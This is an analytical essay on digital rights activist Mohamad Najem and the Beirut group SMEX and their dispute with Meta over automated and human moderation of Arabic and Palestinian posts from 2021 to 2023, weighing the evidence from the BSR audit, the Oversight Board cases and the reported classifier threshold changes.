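# Mohamad Najem and SMEX on the automated moderation of Arabic and Palestinian posts

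## Who Mohamad Najem is and how Meta moderates Arabic posts

Mohamad Najem is the co-founder and executive director of SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut. He and SMEX argue that the large social media companies wrongly remove or hide posts by Arabic speakers, especially Palestinians. Much of the criticism concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which was called Facebook until October 2021. Some of the criticism is political and concerns the governments these companies do business with and the lists of banned groups they apply. The rest is technical. Meta depends on automated systems to find posts that break its rules, and those systems handle spoken Arabic poorly. The dispute drew wide attention in May 2021, when posts about the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. Meta later paid for an outside audit of its conduct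 during that month.

### Career

In 2006 Najem worked in hotel management and took an interest in new online tools. During that year's war between Israel and Lebanon he quit, went to southern Lebanon, where he comes from, and volunteered with a group that repaired water towers and handed out water tanks where Israeli bombing had caused shortages. He told this story in July 2023 to Hannun (2023), managing editor of MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East. He also met his partner, a journalist and photographer. The two began teaching journalists, and later civil society groups, to use technology, and SMEX grew out of that work in 2008. A few years later it turned to what Najem calls digital rights, meaning human rights as they apply online, including free expression, privacy and the way companies moderate content.

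Early on, Najem mostly criticized governments. His articles for Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, deal with internet shutdowns in Iraq, web filtering in Lebanon and a Lebanese surveillance law that the authorities regularly violate. He also challenged companies. In May 2018 Apple's iTunes store refused five songs by the Lebanese band Al-Rahel Al-Kabir that mocked religious fundamentalism and political oppression. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Killing speech softly*, the decision was made by a Dubai contractor that ran the store for the region and cited "local sensitivities". SMEX and the band petitioned Apple, which put the songs up and promised to use another contractor. According to the Wilson Center's short biography *Mohamad Najem*, he completed a Stanford summer fellowship in 2019, and TIME magazine featured him in January 2021 as one of the Arab region's top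 activists.

SMEX now runs a Help Desk for activists, journalists and lawyers who face threats online. Its staff give security advice and check phones for signs of intrusion. In mid-2023, Najem said the desk was getting about 60 requests a month. SMEX also holds Bread&Net, a yearly gathering on technology and human rights, and planned around 80 sessions over three days for the 2023 edition.

### His view of the platforms

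Najem attributes the companies' behaviour mostly to money. He told Hannun that attempts to involve them in SMEX's work fail because they care more about profit. In the uprisings of 2010 and 2011, they supplied the tools that protesters used. Since 2014, he said, they have moved into the Gulf, "normalized their presence with these regimes" and attracted Gulf investment. He cited Saudi holdings of $1.9 billion in Twitter and $2.3 billion in Uber. He thinks the US government encourages this because it would rather see American firms in the Gulf than Chinese ones. In 2018 he had complained that Facebook and Twitter ran their whole Middle East business from the United Arab Emirates. Ranking Digital Rights quoted him as fearing that this could end in "enforcing Gulf social norm[s]" on a region far more varied than the Gulf.

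An office in Dubai and a Saudi shareholding are weak evidence that Meta removed any particular post to please a government. There was stronger evidence of government influence in 2026, when SMEX signed *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia*, a joint statement led by the Saudi human rights group ALQST. The statement reported that Meta had made ALQST's own Facebook page unavailable inside Saudi Arabia at the government's request. Meta's published reports showed more than 100 pages and accounts restricted since March 2026 and cited the Saudi and Emirati cybercrime laws. Meta told the account holders that it had assessed the legal position and taken human rights into account. Because these were country-specific blocks requested by a state, they are relevant to Najem's point about the Gulf but hardly at all to how well software reads Arabic.

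He distrusts new internet regulation in Lebanon because of cybercrime laws like these. He told Hannun that the country's shortage of them was "not a bad thing", and pointed to Jordan, where a new bill that he described as copied from the UAE punished vague offences like "inciting immorality" with fines of 20,000 or 50,000 dinars. The bill also let a prosecutor order content removed from a website or have the site blocked. But he called for more regulation in the United States. He wants a federal privacy law there that is modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and applies worldwide, and he wants it settled whether the platforms are publishers, media companies or something else.

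He can hold both views because the American law he wants would restrict companies to protect their users, while the Jordanian one restricts users to benefit the state. He does not oppose all legislation in Lebanon either. Around 2019, he complained to DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that the country's new data protection law, first drafted in 2004, failed to protect personal data from the state. The harder difficulty is that he also believes democratic governments are learning from authoritarian ones and that Washington shields the companies in the Gulf, so he is asking a legislature he only half trusts to protect users. A privacy law would also do little for someone whose post has disappeared.

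The MERIP interview does not discuss Palestinian posts, and Najem's direct statements about their removal seem to be few; most of what SMEX has published on the subject is credited to other people or to no one. One exception is an undated Jerusalem24 radio item, apparently from May 2021, titled *The right ways to spread the Palestinian narrative on social media*. In it Najem says that the platforms remove all content supporting Palestinians because they have adopted the Israeli narrative, and that artificial intelligence deletes it before anyone sees it. "All" cannot be literally true, since he went on to suggest ways of keeping such posts up, such as putting symbols or spaces between the letters of a word. His claim about the platforms' motive is also separate from his claim about how they delete posts, because a company with no view on the conflict would still delete innocent posts if its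 software misread them.

### One post through the system

Suppose a woman in Nablus posts a photograph of a cousin's funeral. The caption, in Palestinian dialect, names the armed group whose flag hangs behind the coffin. Meta's dangerous organisations policy forbids praise or support for people and groups on a list that Meta does not publish. She has only described the scene, so assume the post breaks no rule.

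Meta can notice a post in two ways. Another user may report it, sometimes as part of a campaign. Ranking Digital Rights describes how Facebook suspended Arabic atheist groups in 2016 after mass reporting, although the company maintains that the number of reports alone does not get a post removed. Software may also find the post before anyone reports it, which is called proactive detection. *The flaws in the content moderation system* (Aspen and Singh, 2020) cites Facebook's figure that its tools found 94.5 percent of hate speech before a user reported it, but this figure does not show how many of the posts really were hate speech.

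Meta finds posts that may break its rules with a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a given rule. In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), Mona Elswah, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, draws on research from 2020 to explain that Facebook scores posts for the likelihood that they violate its terrorism policies. Specialised reviewers see the highest-scoring posts first and usually make the final decision. When the system's confidence is high, however, it can remove a post or reduce its visibility without waiting for a reviewer.

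The confidence threshold is the score at which the system removes a post without waiting for a reviewer. With a threshold of 0.9 (an invented figure), a score of 0.93 takes the funeral photograph down at once, and a score of 0.7 sends it to a reviewer. Removing it would be a false positive, because the photograph broke no rule. A false negative is a post that breaks a rule and stays up. Many false positives amount to over-enforcement, and many false negatives to under-enforcement. For any one classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Lowering it, as Meta did during the Gaza war, catches more real violations but also removes more posts that break no rule, such as funeral photographs.

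Facebook seems to over-moderate some Arabic content while leaving up other posts that violate its standards, as Elswah (2024) argues in *Does AI Understand Arabic?*. An overly strict threshold alone should produce few false negatives, so finding both errors suggests that the scores are poor or that reviewers judge posts poorly.

Users can see when Meta removes a post. Meta can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people, which users call shadow-banning. A former Meta policy employee told Elswah that this can apply to accounts that often violate the rules or to whole topics. A Moroccan creator in the same study said that their Instagram stories usually drew 20,000 viewers, but those mentioning Palestine drew barely 1,000. The drop could also mean that viewers lost interest, and people outside Meta cannot easily tell which was the cause.

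Meta may then penalize the account as well as the post. An-Najah News reported that in November 2020 the Palestinian press freedom group MADA counted five journalists and media workers in Gaza whose accounts Facebook had suspended, closed or restricted. One could not use his account for a month. Facebook closed the photojournalist Mariam Abu Duqa's page, which had 23,000 followers, after she posted a picture of a Palestinian faction's military display.

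Facebook offers an appeal as the last step, but it has not always worked. Imad Jibreen, a freelance journalist in the West Bank, lost three Facebook pages in May 2020, when the company deactivated the accounts of at least 52 Palestinians. In Middle East Eye's *Facebook deactivates dozens of accounts of Palestinian journalists and activists*, he recounts hearing that nothing would bring the pages back. Users like him often turn to civil society groups, which pass cases to contacts inside the companies. Employees told Elswah that this is now a routine channel, but digital rights advocates told her that a reply can take months.

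### Why Arabic is hard for it

More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic. Newspapers and official documents use Modern Standard Arabic, but everyday speech and much of what people post are in dialects that vary by country. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Aspen and Singh note that Modern Standard Arabic was one of five languages Facebook used to train its moderation tools, and they doubt that those tools are as accurate on the dialects. Facebook said in 2020 that it ran hate speech classifiers in over 40 languages, including Arabic, but it did not publish a success rate for any individual language.

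A classifier learns from examples, and for many dialects good examples are scarce. Over 100 million people speak the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, yet researchers class it as "low-resource". A language researcher at a social media company told Elswah that models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic do worse than those trained on the standard language. Posts are also harder to classify when users write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, a style known as Arabizi, or switch to French mid-sentence. Some users drop the dots from letters or stretch words with extra spaces to evade the filters, much as Najem advised on the radio, but these methods become less effective as the companies retrain the filters.

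The labels can also be wrong, because outside firms often give a text in any dialect to any Arabic speaker, and people mislabel dialects they don't know. A classifier trained on those labels learns the mistakes. Creators in the Maghreb told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people say in prayer and in joy but which also appears in terrorist videos. One researcher's explanation was that nobody involved in training the company's models had known enough to object.

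The human reviewers who should correct such errors also struggle with dialects. Moderators for both Meta and TikTok said that they received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever their own dialect, and that this frequently led to mistakes. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each, which left little time to work out what a word meant.

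Elswah's study concerns North Africa and draws on interviews with six moderators and six current or former company staff. Palestinian Arabic belongs to the eastern group of dialects, and the software may handle it better or worse than the North African ones. Some of the difficulty also comes from how much the company spends. After the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, Facebook hired 100 Burmese speakers to build a set of labelled hate speech and trained a classifier on it, which Aspen and Singh take as proof that the company can fill such gaps when it chooses to. This is consistent with Najem's complaint about profit. But even a classifier that handled every dialect perfectly would still enforce the company's banned list. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company had compiled that list from American, British and EU lists and that its bias came from theirs.

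### SMEX on Palestinian speech, 2017–2020

SMEX took up Palestinian speech in July 2017 with a post against a Palestinian cybercrime law. A year later it turned to the platforms, accusing Twitter of yielding to Israel by blocking 35 accounts. JTA (2018) reported that the accounts had ties to Hamas and Hezbollah, and that Twitter hid them only inside Israel, after a minister had threatened legal action. In September 2020 SMEX's Abed Kataya wrote about an online university seminar with Leila Khaled, a veteran of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. Zoom cancelled the seminar, Facebook removed the event page, and YouTube cut the broadcast after 23 minutes. Zoom said it was worried about the US law against material support for terrorism, according to The Intercept (2020), so US regulation of the platforms does not always have the effect Najem hopes for. An article by Amjad Yaghi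 that October opened with a Palestinian journalist whose Facebook account had just disappeared for the tenth time. In these first disputes with the platforms, the pressure came from a government or from campaigners, and classifiers played no evident part. SMEX complained about moderation systems on 17 December 2020, in an open letter to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that it signed with dozens of other groups. EFF (2020), an American digital rights organisation, reproduced the letter in full. The signatories cited Facebook's suspension that May of at least 52 accounts belonging to Palestinian activists and journalists. They asked for moderators who understand the dialects of all 22 Arab states, and for notice and timely appeals, objecting that users often had no way to reach a human moderator. They also wrote that removals had become too frequent and systematic to be considered "transitory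 errors in automated decision-making".

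## The May 2021 removals and the audit that followed

In spring 2021, four Palestinian families faced eviction in an Israeli court case over disputed homes in Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Protests and clashes spread to al-Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Israeli police entered the mosque during prayers on 7 May and raided it on 10 May, injuring hundreds of worshippers. The al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, gave Israel until six that evening to withdraw, then fired rockets at Jerusalem. The war that followed lasted eleven days, and 254 Palestinians and 12 people in Israel died, by the Washington Post's count.

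### What users saw and how Facebook explained it

The first complaints concerned Instagram stories, posts that move to the user's private archive after 24 hours. On 6 May Hind Khoudary, a Palestinian journalist in Turkey, found that posts about Sheikh Jarrah in her archive would not load. Gebeily reports in *Instagram, Twitter blame glitches for deleting Palestinian posts* that only some came back the next day. Instagram blamed an automated update that made re-shared content appear to be missing, and said it had also affected posts about Colombia and about indigenous people in the United States and Canada. Mona Shtaya of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, called this "neither logical nor convincing", as CJR reported. But the company's account of the bug holds up fairly well, because a fault that also hid posts about Colombia is hard to explain as an attack on Palestinians,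 and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the consultancy that later reviewed the company's conduct, also described a worldwide fault on 5 and 6 May.

Instagram removed videos of the police raids tagged #AlAqsa, in English or Arabic, or hid them from search. BuzzFeed News obtained an internal Facebook post of 12 May that attributed this to the mosque sharing its name with the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, a Palestinian armed group under US sanctions. Several news reports blamed an algorithm, while Facebook blamed human error. BSR found that a worker at an outside contractor had copied terms from an updated US Treasury list and put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags. A blocklist only matches strings of letters, so the mistake had nothing to do with dialect or with the scores that a classifier gives to posts.

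Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's head of policy for the region until 2017, told BuzzFeed News that this was "a lame excuse", because the company employed terrorism experts who knew the difference. He suspected that the company was afraid of upsetting Israeli interests. BSR's account largely resolves his objection, since those experts apparently did not have to approve the entry. Meta later made their approval a requirement.

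Other users lost their accounts, or could not post, livestream or like posts. Instagram and Twitter said that automated systems had suspended accounts in error. Human Rights Watch (2021) examined three posts that Instagram had removed as hate speech: a screenshot of New York Times opinion headlines with a comment that Palestinians should never concede their rights, a political cartoon, and a photograph of an apartment building that, according to its caption, Israeli missiles had since struck. Instagram restored all three after complaints.

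7amleh recorded 500 cases of removal or restriction between 6 and 19 May, half of them on Instagram and 35 percent on Facebook. Users got no warning or notice in 46 percent of the Instagram removals. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that every case was unjustified, because Facebook would not discuss individual accounts. The complaints also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the company knew how many posts it had removed.

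Many people also suspected that posts were reaching fewer people, and they were partly right. BSR found that during the crisis Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly re-shared content in Israel and Palestine, whatever its subject, to lower the risk of violence. Facebook had not publicly acknowledged this measure when Human Rights Watch wrote in October 2021. Users could not have known about it, because Meta does not notify people when it shows their posts to fewer viewers.

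### The petition of 11 May

SMEX first responded on 7 May by signing Access Now's *Sheikh Jarrah*, a joint statement to Facebook and Twitter from about 30 organisations. Four days later it started a petition, *#SavePalestinianVoices*, with 7amleh and five other groups. SMEX wrote that Facebook had reported two "technical issues" in 48 hours, both targeting Palestinians. It found the timing so improbable that it rejected the explanations as "false excuses" and attributed the errors to an attempt to silence Palestinians.

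SMEX did not say which two issues it meant, and Global Voices' *Several NGOs denounce censorship of Palestinian voices by tech companies* (2021) pointed out that it had not dated them. BSR later mentioned two Instagram glitches that affected stories on 5 and 6 May, which would fit the 48 hours. If SMEX meant those glitches, its premise was wrong, because they affected users worldwide. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because far more people than usual were posting about Jerusalem that week. Any fault in Instagram would have hit many of those posts, and the people affected would have had good reason to notice.

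SMEX's demands do not depend on that suspicion. It asked both companies to investigate the removals, publish the reasons, restore wrongly removed posts and accounts, and tell each user which rule a post had broken. It also wanted detailed figures on requests from the Israeli Cyber Unit, a government office that asks platforms to remove posts under the platforms' own rules. It asked the companies to promise to resist government and court orders that violated international law, and to follow the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for notice, appeals and published data. It also asked Facebook to follow its own human rights policy.

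SMEX now called on the companies to "cease automatic and AI moderation targeting Palestinian content" until human moderators had reviewed the content, a demand that was not in the statement of 7 May. Under such a rule, software could presumably still flag the funeral photograph from Nablus, but a high score alone would no longer be enough to remove it.

Having a human reviewer check every suspect post before removal would have prevented some wrong removals, but only if the reviewers judged the posts correctly. It would also have left real incitement up longer, and BSR found incitement against both Palestinians and Israelis on the platforms. Staff told BSR that the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days and that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to cope.

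The petition page shows 6,847 signatures. In June SMEX joined the Stop Silencing Palestine campaign, which EFF launched with 7amleh, Access Now and others, according to the Samir Kassir Foundation's *Tell Facebook* (2021). Najem seems to have made no public statement on the removals apart from his undated radio comments. When SMEX wrote about them that autumn, it quoted his colleague Majd Al-Shihabi.

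### Errors by human reviewers

A case from 10 May shows how human review could fail. A Facebook user in Egypt shared an Al Jazeera post reporting the al-Qassam ultimatum and added one word, "Ooh". Another user reported it as terrorism. An Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it under the dangerous organisations policy, and the user appealed. A reviewer in Southeast Asia, who spoke no Arabic and relied on a machine translation, upheld the removal. Facebook barred the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming and advertising for 30 days. Al Jazeera's original post stayed up throughout.

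Facebook restored the post only after the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to rule on individual posts, took the case. According to the Board's September 2021 decision, *Shared Al Jazeera post*, Facebook blamed a routing error for the second review and could not explain either reviewer's judgment because moderators do not have to record their reasons. Software neither found the post nor decided to remove it, so SMEX's demand for human review would not have prevented its removal. The Board called for an independent examination of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including in its use of automation. It also asked how many official and unofficial requests Israel had made during the conflict. Facebook replied that it had received no valid legal request about this post and declined to say more.

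SMEX and eight other organisations welcomed the decision. They asked Facebook to disclose publicly where it used machine learning on content about Palestine, which classifiers were involved, and what their error rates were. This request was more specific than those in the May petition.

Some error rates came out a month later in the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to US regulators and Congress. Dawn's *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), an Associated Press report, describes the documents on Arabic, which predate the May war. Facebook had found that it erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. According to one document, the company relied too much on automated filters in the Arab world, which led to "a lot of false positives". According to another, it was "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content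 in Arabic".

The appeals figure doesn't mean that half of all Arabic removals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. The error rate was probably lower among removals that nobody appealed. The Associated Press reported that reviewers had wrongly flagged a set of Egyptian posts 90 percent of the time, but that figure is also hard to generalize because, according to Wired's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, those posts all came from one journalist.

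The documents described by the Associated Press deal more with a shortage of competent reviewers than with a shortage of training data. The Casablanca office claimed it could handle every dialect, but according to one document it should not have been receiving posts from outside North Africa. Reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi Arabic was "close to non-existent". The two shortages are connected because Meta trains its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes.

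### What BSR examined

Meta commissioned the audit from BSR in September 2021. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) published the results a year later in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also studied individual removals and account restrictions, and internal data on how people and software had handled Arabic and Hebrew posts.

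The published report contains almost no figures. BSR explained that Meta's data was not good enough for formal disclosure, and that there was no "ground truth" for how much content Meta ought to have removed, because nobody had measured how common violations were in Israel and Palestine. BSR says in the report's disclaimer that it should not count as an audit, though people usually call it one.

BSR found that Meta had both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta had removed harmless Arabic posts, left up praise of Hamas, and restricted some Israeli accounts by mistake. Arabic speakers experienced more over-enforcement per user, while Hebrew content had more under-enforcement. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

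The rate of proactive detection, before any user report, was "significantly higher" for Arabic than for Hebrew. SMEX cited this as support for its statement that over-enforcement mostly hit Palestinian content, but a higher detection rate doesn't show more wrongful enforcement. In an invented example, software flags 900 Arabic posts, 90 of them innocent, and 50 Hebrew posts, 25 of them innocent. Detection is far higher in Arabic, but the error rate is 10 percent, compared with 50 percent in Hebrew. A high detection rate mainly shows that the company is searching harder. BSR attributed most of the gap to the lack of a Hebrew classifier and to rules that follow American terrorism law.

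BSR based its finding of over-enforcement on data on mistaken removals, adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, and on individual cases and interviews. This evidence supports the claim that an Arabic speaker was more likely than a Hebrew speaker to lose an innocent post, but it does not prove that decisions about Arabic posts were less accurate. If Meta removes 200 posts from one group and 20 from an equally large one, and a tenth of the removals in each group are mistaken, the first group loses 20 innocent posts and the second loses two. BSR acknowledged that it could not account for differences in how often each group broke the rules.

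BSR judged accuracy from what it learned about the system. It considered Arabic classifiers "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic because the dialect is less common and because the training data probably repeated reviewers' mistakes. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Hebrew is more standardized and spoken mainly in Israel, so BSR thought it highly likely that Hebrew reviewers understood the context. These are reasons to expect more errors in Arabic, and the Facebook Papers and the Al Jazeera case make them more credible, but BSR published no measured error rate for any Arabic classifier.

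Each wrongful removal also put a strike on the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts lower in other people's feeds. A successful appeal cancelled the strike, but users who had not appealed still had theirs when BSR published its report.

### Posts that break the rule as written

For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen collected 448 Arabic posts, beginning on 23 May 2021, from users who said Facebook had deleted them. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against a translation of Facebook's rules. About 60 percent of annotators saw no violation, and 71 percent personally thought the posts should have stayed up.

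The sample was far from representative. One of the researchers advertised the survey on his own Facebook account, and 44 percent of the posts came from Egypt but only 4 percent from Palestine. Two thirds of the participants had appealed, but only 16 had succeeded, a far lower success rate than the one in Facebook's documents. One likely reason is that the survey asked for deleted posts, so people whose posts had been restored had less reason to take part.

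About 41 percent of the posts concerned Palestinian armed or political groups and their leaders, mainly in support of them. Facebook's policy forbids praise of Hamas, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would flag posts that praise it. Annotators who disagree with Facebook about these posts may be rejecting the rule or reading it more narrowly than the company does. The study is therefore better evidence that Arab users and Facebook disagree over what the rules should cover than that software misinterprets Arabic.

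BSR's finding of bias depends heavily on the same rule. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, where a company deliberately treats people differently, but it found "various instances" of unintentional bias, where a neutral policy affects some people more than others. Official terrorist lists focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and groups. Hamas governs Gaza, but Meta made no exception for praising a banned group's work as a government, so Palestinians could not share some kinds of political opinion that Israelis could. Penalties under this policy were also particularly steep.

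### SMEX's objections

Access Now welcomed the report, writing "Now we have the receipts". SMEX used it to support a stronger charge, writing in its own article on the report that Meta had "deliberately censored hashtags", removed posts and limited the distribution of Palestinian content. In the same article, SMEX conceded that there is "no hard evidence of intentional bias". BSR's account of the #AlAqsa block contradicts the word "deliberately", unless it means only that someone intentionally added the hashtag to a list. SMEX also treated classifier errors as an established cause, although BSR had called them a possible cause that Meta should investigate.

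SMEX made a better argument about intent in a joint statement with 71 partners, which Human Rights Watch (2022) also published. The signatories had warned Meta for years that its moderation harmed Palestinians. They argued that even if the bias began by accident, Meta's failure to act on what it knew meant that "the unintentional became intentional". The Facebook Papers support the claim that Meta knew, since they show staff describing wrongful Arabic removals before May 2021. Neglecting a known harm makes Meta more responsible for the errors, but it doesn't show that Meta set out to silence anyone, which is what BSR meant by intentional bias.

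SMEX's complaint about missing data was well founded. BSR gave no figures on removals or on requests from the Cyber Unit. It recommended that Meta publish the number of government requests but did not examine their effect in May. The joint statement said that Meta had historically complied with about 90 percent of the unit's requests. That figure comes from a 2018 report by Israel's State Attorney, which gave it for all platforms combined, though Human Rights Watch knew of no occasion on which Facebook had disputed it. Even if confirmed, the rate would not show how many of the posts broke Facebook's rules. Outsiders would need to see the requests and the posts to judge that, and Facebook had refused to give its own Oversight Board even the numbers. Facebook told the Associated Press that any suggestion that it removed content "solely under pressure from the Israeli government" was completely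 inaccurate.

Meta (2022) promised to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and part of four more. It was still assessing six and declined to fund research into how terrorism law should apply to social media. It said it had launched a Hebrew classifier and begun experiments on one that could tell Arabic dialects apart. SMEX criticized a footnote in which Meta said that nothing in its response was an "admission, agreement with, or acceptance of" BSR's findings or methods. Meta (2023) repeated the disclaimer in its progress update a year later.

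## Automated enforcement during the Gaza war

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza. Violent posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta classed the attack as terrorism, so its dangerous organisations policy now banned praise of the attack as well as of Hamas.

Meta announced emergency measures on 13 October. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) lists a special operations centre, more reviewers for Hebrew and Arabic, and a lower threshold at which software would stop recommending posts that might break the rules. Meta also gave accounts no strike when software removed a copy of a video that staff had already judged to break the rules. The company warned that "content that doesn't violate our policies may be removed in error" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource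 Centre). Days later, Meta changed the default setting for who could comment on some users' new public posts (Morris, 2023, *Facebook is changing its comment settings*).

SMEX replied on 27 October with an article by Dionysia Peppa, whose title alleged that Meta "continues to systematically censor the Palestinian narrative", as it had since Sheikh Jarrah. Najem seems to have made no dated statement about removals during the war. Most of the measures Meta had announced covered the whole region, or both languages. The Wall Street Journal had published better evidence of unequal treatment on 21 October.

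### The lower threshold for Palestinian comments

*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) uses internal documents to describe Meta's response to a wave of hateful comments on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment only if its software rated it at least 80 percent likely to be hostile. According to *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Ynetnews' summary of the Wall Street Journal story, Meta lowered this threshold to 40 percent for the region. That worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold to 25 percent only there. A spokesperson told the Journal that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum, since Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally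 around the world.

The following invented numbers illustrate the effect. Software scores 10,000 comments, of which 1,200 break the rules. Of the 400 comments that score 80 percent or more, 360 are violations. Of the 1,600 that score between 25 and 80 percent, 640 are violations. Of the remaining 8,000, which score below 25 percent, 200 are violations the software failed to recognize.

| Threshold | Rightly hidden | Wrongly hidden | Violations left up |
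|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 360 | 40 | 840 |
| 25 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The lower threshold catches nearly three times as many violations, but it hides 25 times as many innocent comments.

Meta's reason for the change has some merit. Where more comments break the rules, a comment with a middling score is more likely to be a violation, so a lower threshold wrongly hides fewer comments for each violation it catches. But this holds only if the software classifies Palestinian comments about as accurately as others, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools had performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect. If only 320 of the 1,600 middling comments were violations, the 25 percent threshold would hide 680 comments rightly and 1,320 wrongly. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without Meta's scores and a check of the hidden comments.

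Meta was also less able to find hostile comments in Hebrew. Soon after 7 October, Meta admitted internally that it was not using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data, according to the Middle East Institute. This makes the reported success in Israel hard to interpret, since Meta may have noticed fewer hostile comments there.

The threshold change is strong evidence that Meta treated people differently based on where they were. It is weaker evidence about removals, because the change applied to hiding comments. It doesn't show that Meta wanted to suppress a political view, though Meta knew, or should have known, that the change would hide more innocent Palestinian comments.

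### Removals without a human decision

Meta also lowered the threshold for removing graphic violence, a change it confirmed to the Oversight Board. The lower threshold applied to posts from both Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta said it had put safety first while its capacity for human review was limited. It had not restored the old threshold by 11 December 2023.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, issued that month, gives an example of how this system could treat a post. In November an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Software removed it under a rule against showing internal organs. Software also rejected the user's appeal, because the classifier was highly confident that the video broke the rule. After the Board chose the case, Meta concluded that it could not tell whether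 any organs were visible, and it restored the video behind a warning screen.

This case supports SMEX's 2021 demand for human review better than the Al Jazeera post did, since human reviewers had made the mistakes in that earlier case. But it is not a clear example of harm from the lower threshold, because the video's score was so high that it might well have been removed under the old one. Nor was the removal caused by software misreading Arabic, since the decision was based on the images. The Board also found that Meta's systems did not seem able to take account of a caption that condemned the violence. It objected, too, that Meta kept the restored video out of recommendations to adults, which reduced its reach.

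Other cases are harder to explain. Global Voices' *Digital blackout* (2023) reports that Meta suspended the account of Motaz Azaiza, a photojournalist in Gaza, after he filmed the aftermath of a bombardment that had killed at least 15 of his relatives. Instagram restored the account a day later. The news site Mondoweiss said that Instagram had removed one of its video reports as soon as it was published, for praise or support of a dangerous organisation. The speed suggests that software made the decision. In another case, Instagram hid a comment that consisted of three Palestinian flag emojis, so poor handling of Arabic cannot explain the decision.

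Meta blamed technical faults for some of the complaints. When users said that their stories about Gaza were reaching fewer people, it blamed a bug that had "affected accounts equally around the globe", as Capelouto (2023) reported in *Meta responds to allegations of Instagram shadow-ban for pro-Palestine content*. Instagram's translation tool also produced a sentence about "Palestinian terrorists" for some users whose profiles contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Meta apparently fixed the fault. The tool mishandled an ordinary Arabic phrase, but it was translating profiles, not deciding which posts to remove.

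### What complaints can show

In October 2023 Human Rights Watch asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of online censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. It had received 1,285 reports by 28 November. It discarded those with too little evidence and screened the rest for incitement to violence or hatred, which left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestine. Its report on the cases, *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), describes six kinds of restriction, including removed posts, suspended accounts and reduced reach, each of which occurred at least 100 times. In over 300 cases users could not appeal.

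Because people chose whether to submit reports, the ratio of 1,049 to one does not measure the ratio of Meta's mistakes. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this and limited its findings on trends to the 1,050 cases, although it also called the censorship "systemic and global". Most of the posts were in English, which matters for SMEX's argument because poor handling of Arabic dialects cannot account for most of the cases. Human Rights Watch blamed the dangerous organisations policy, inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts, government requests and heavy use of automation, but it could not tell how much each had contributed.

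Collected complaints can show that a kind of error happens. A single screenshot of a harmless post and its removal notice can do this, and hundreds make it implausible that the error is isolated. Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of removals. If Meta removed 2,000 posts about Palestine and 1,050 of those removals were wrong, its error rate would be more than half. If it removed two million over the same period, 1,050 mistakes would be about one in 1,900. The true number of mistakes would also be higher than the number of complaints, because many people never complain.

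The number of complaints does not reliably show trends in censorship. 7amleh's *Digital Suppression During War* (2023) counts 336 cases of censorship on Meta's platforms in the first month of the war, fewer than the 500 cases 7amleh had recorded across all platforms in two weeks of May 2021. Yet Human Rights Watch judged the 2023 wave to be the biggest so far. The 2023 count may be low because people in Gaza often had no internet connection that October, and some users may have reported to Human Rights Watch instead.

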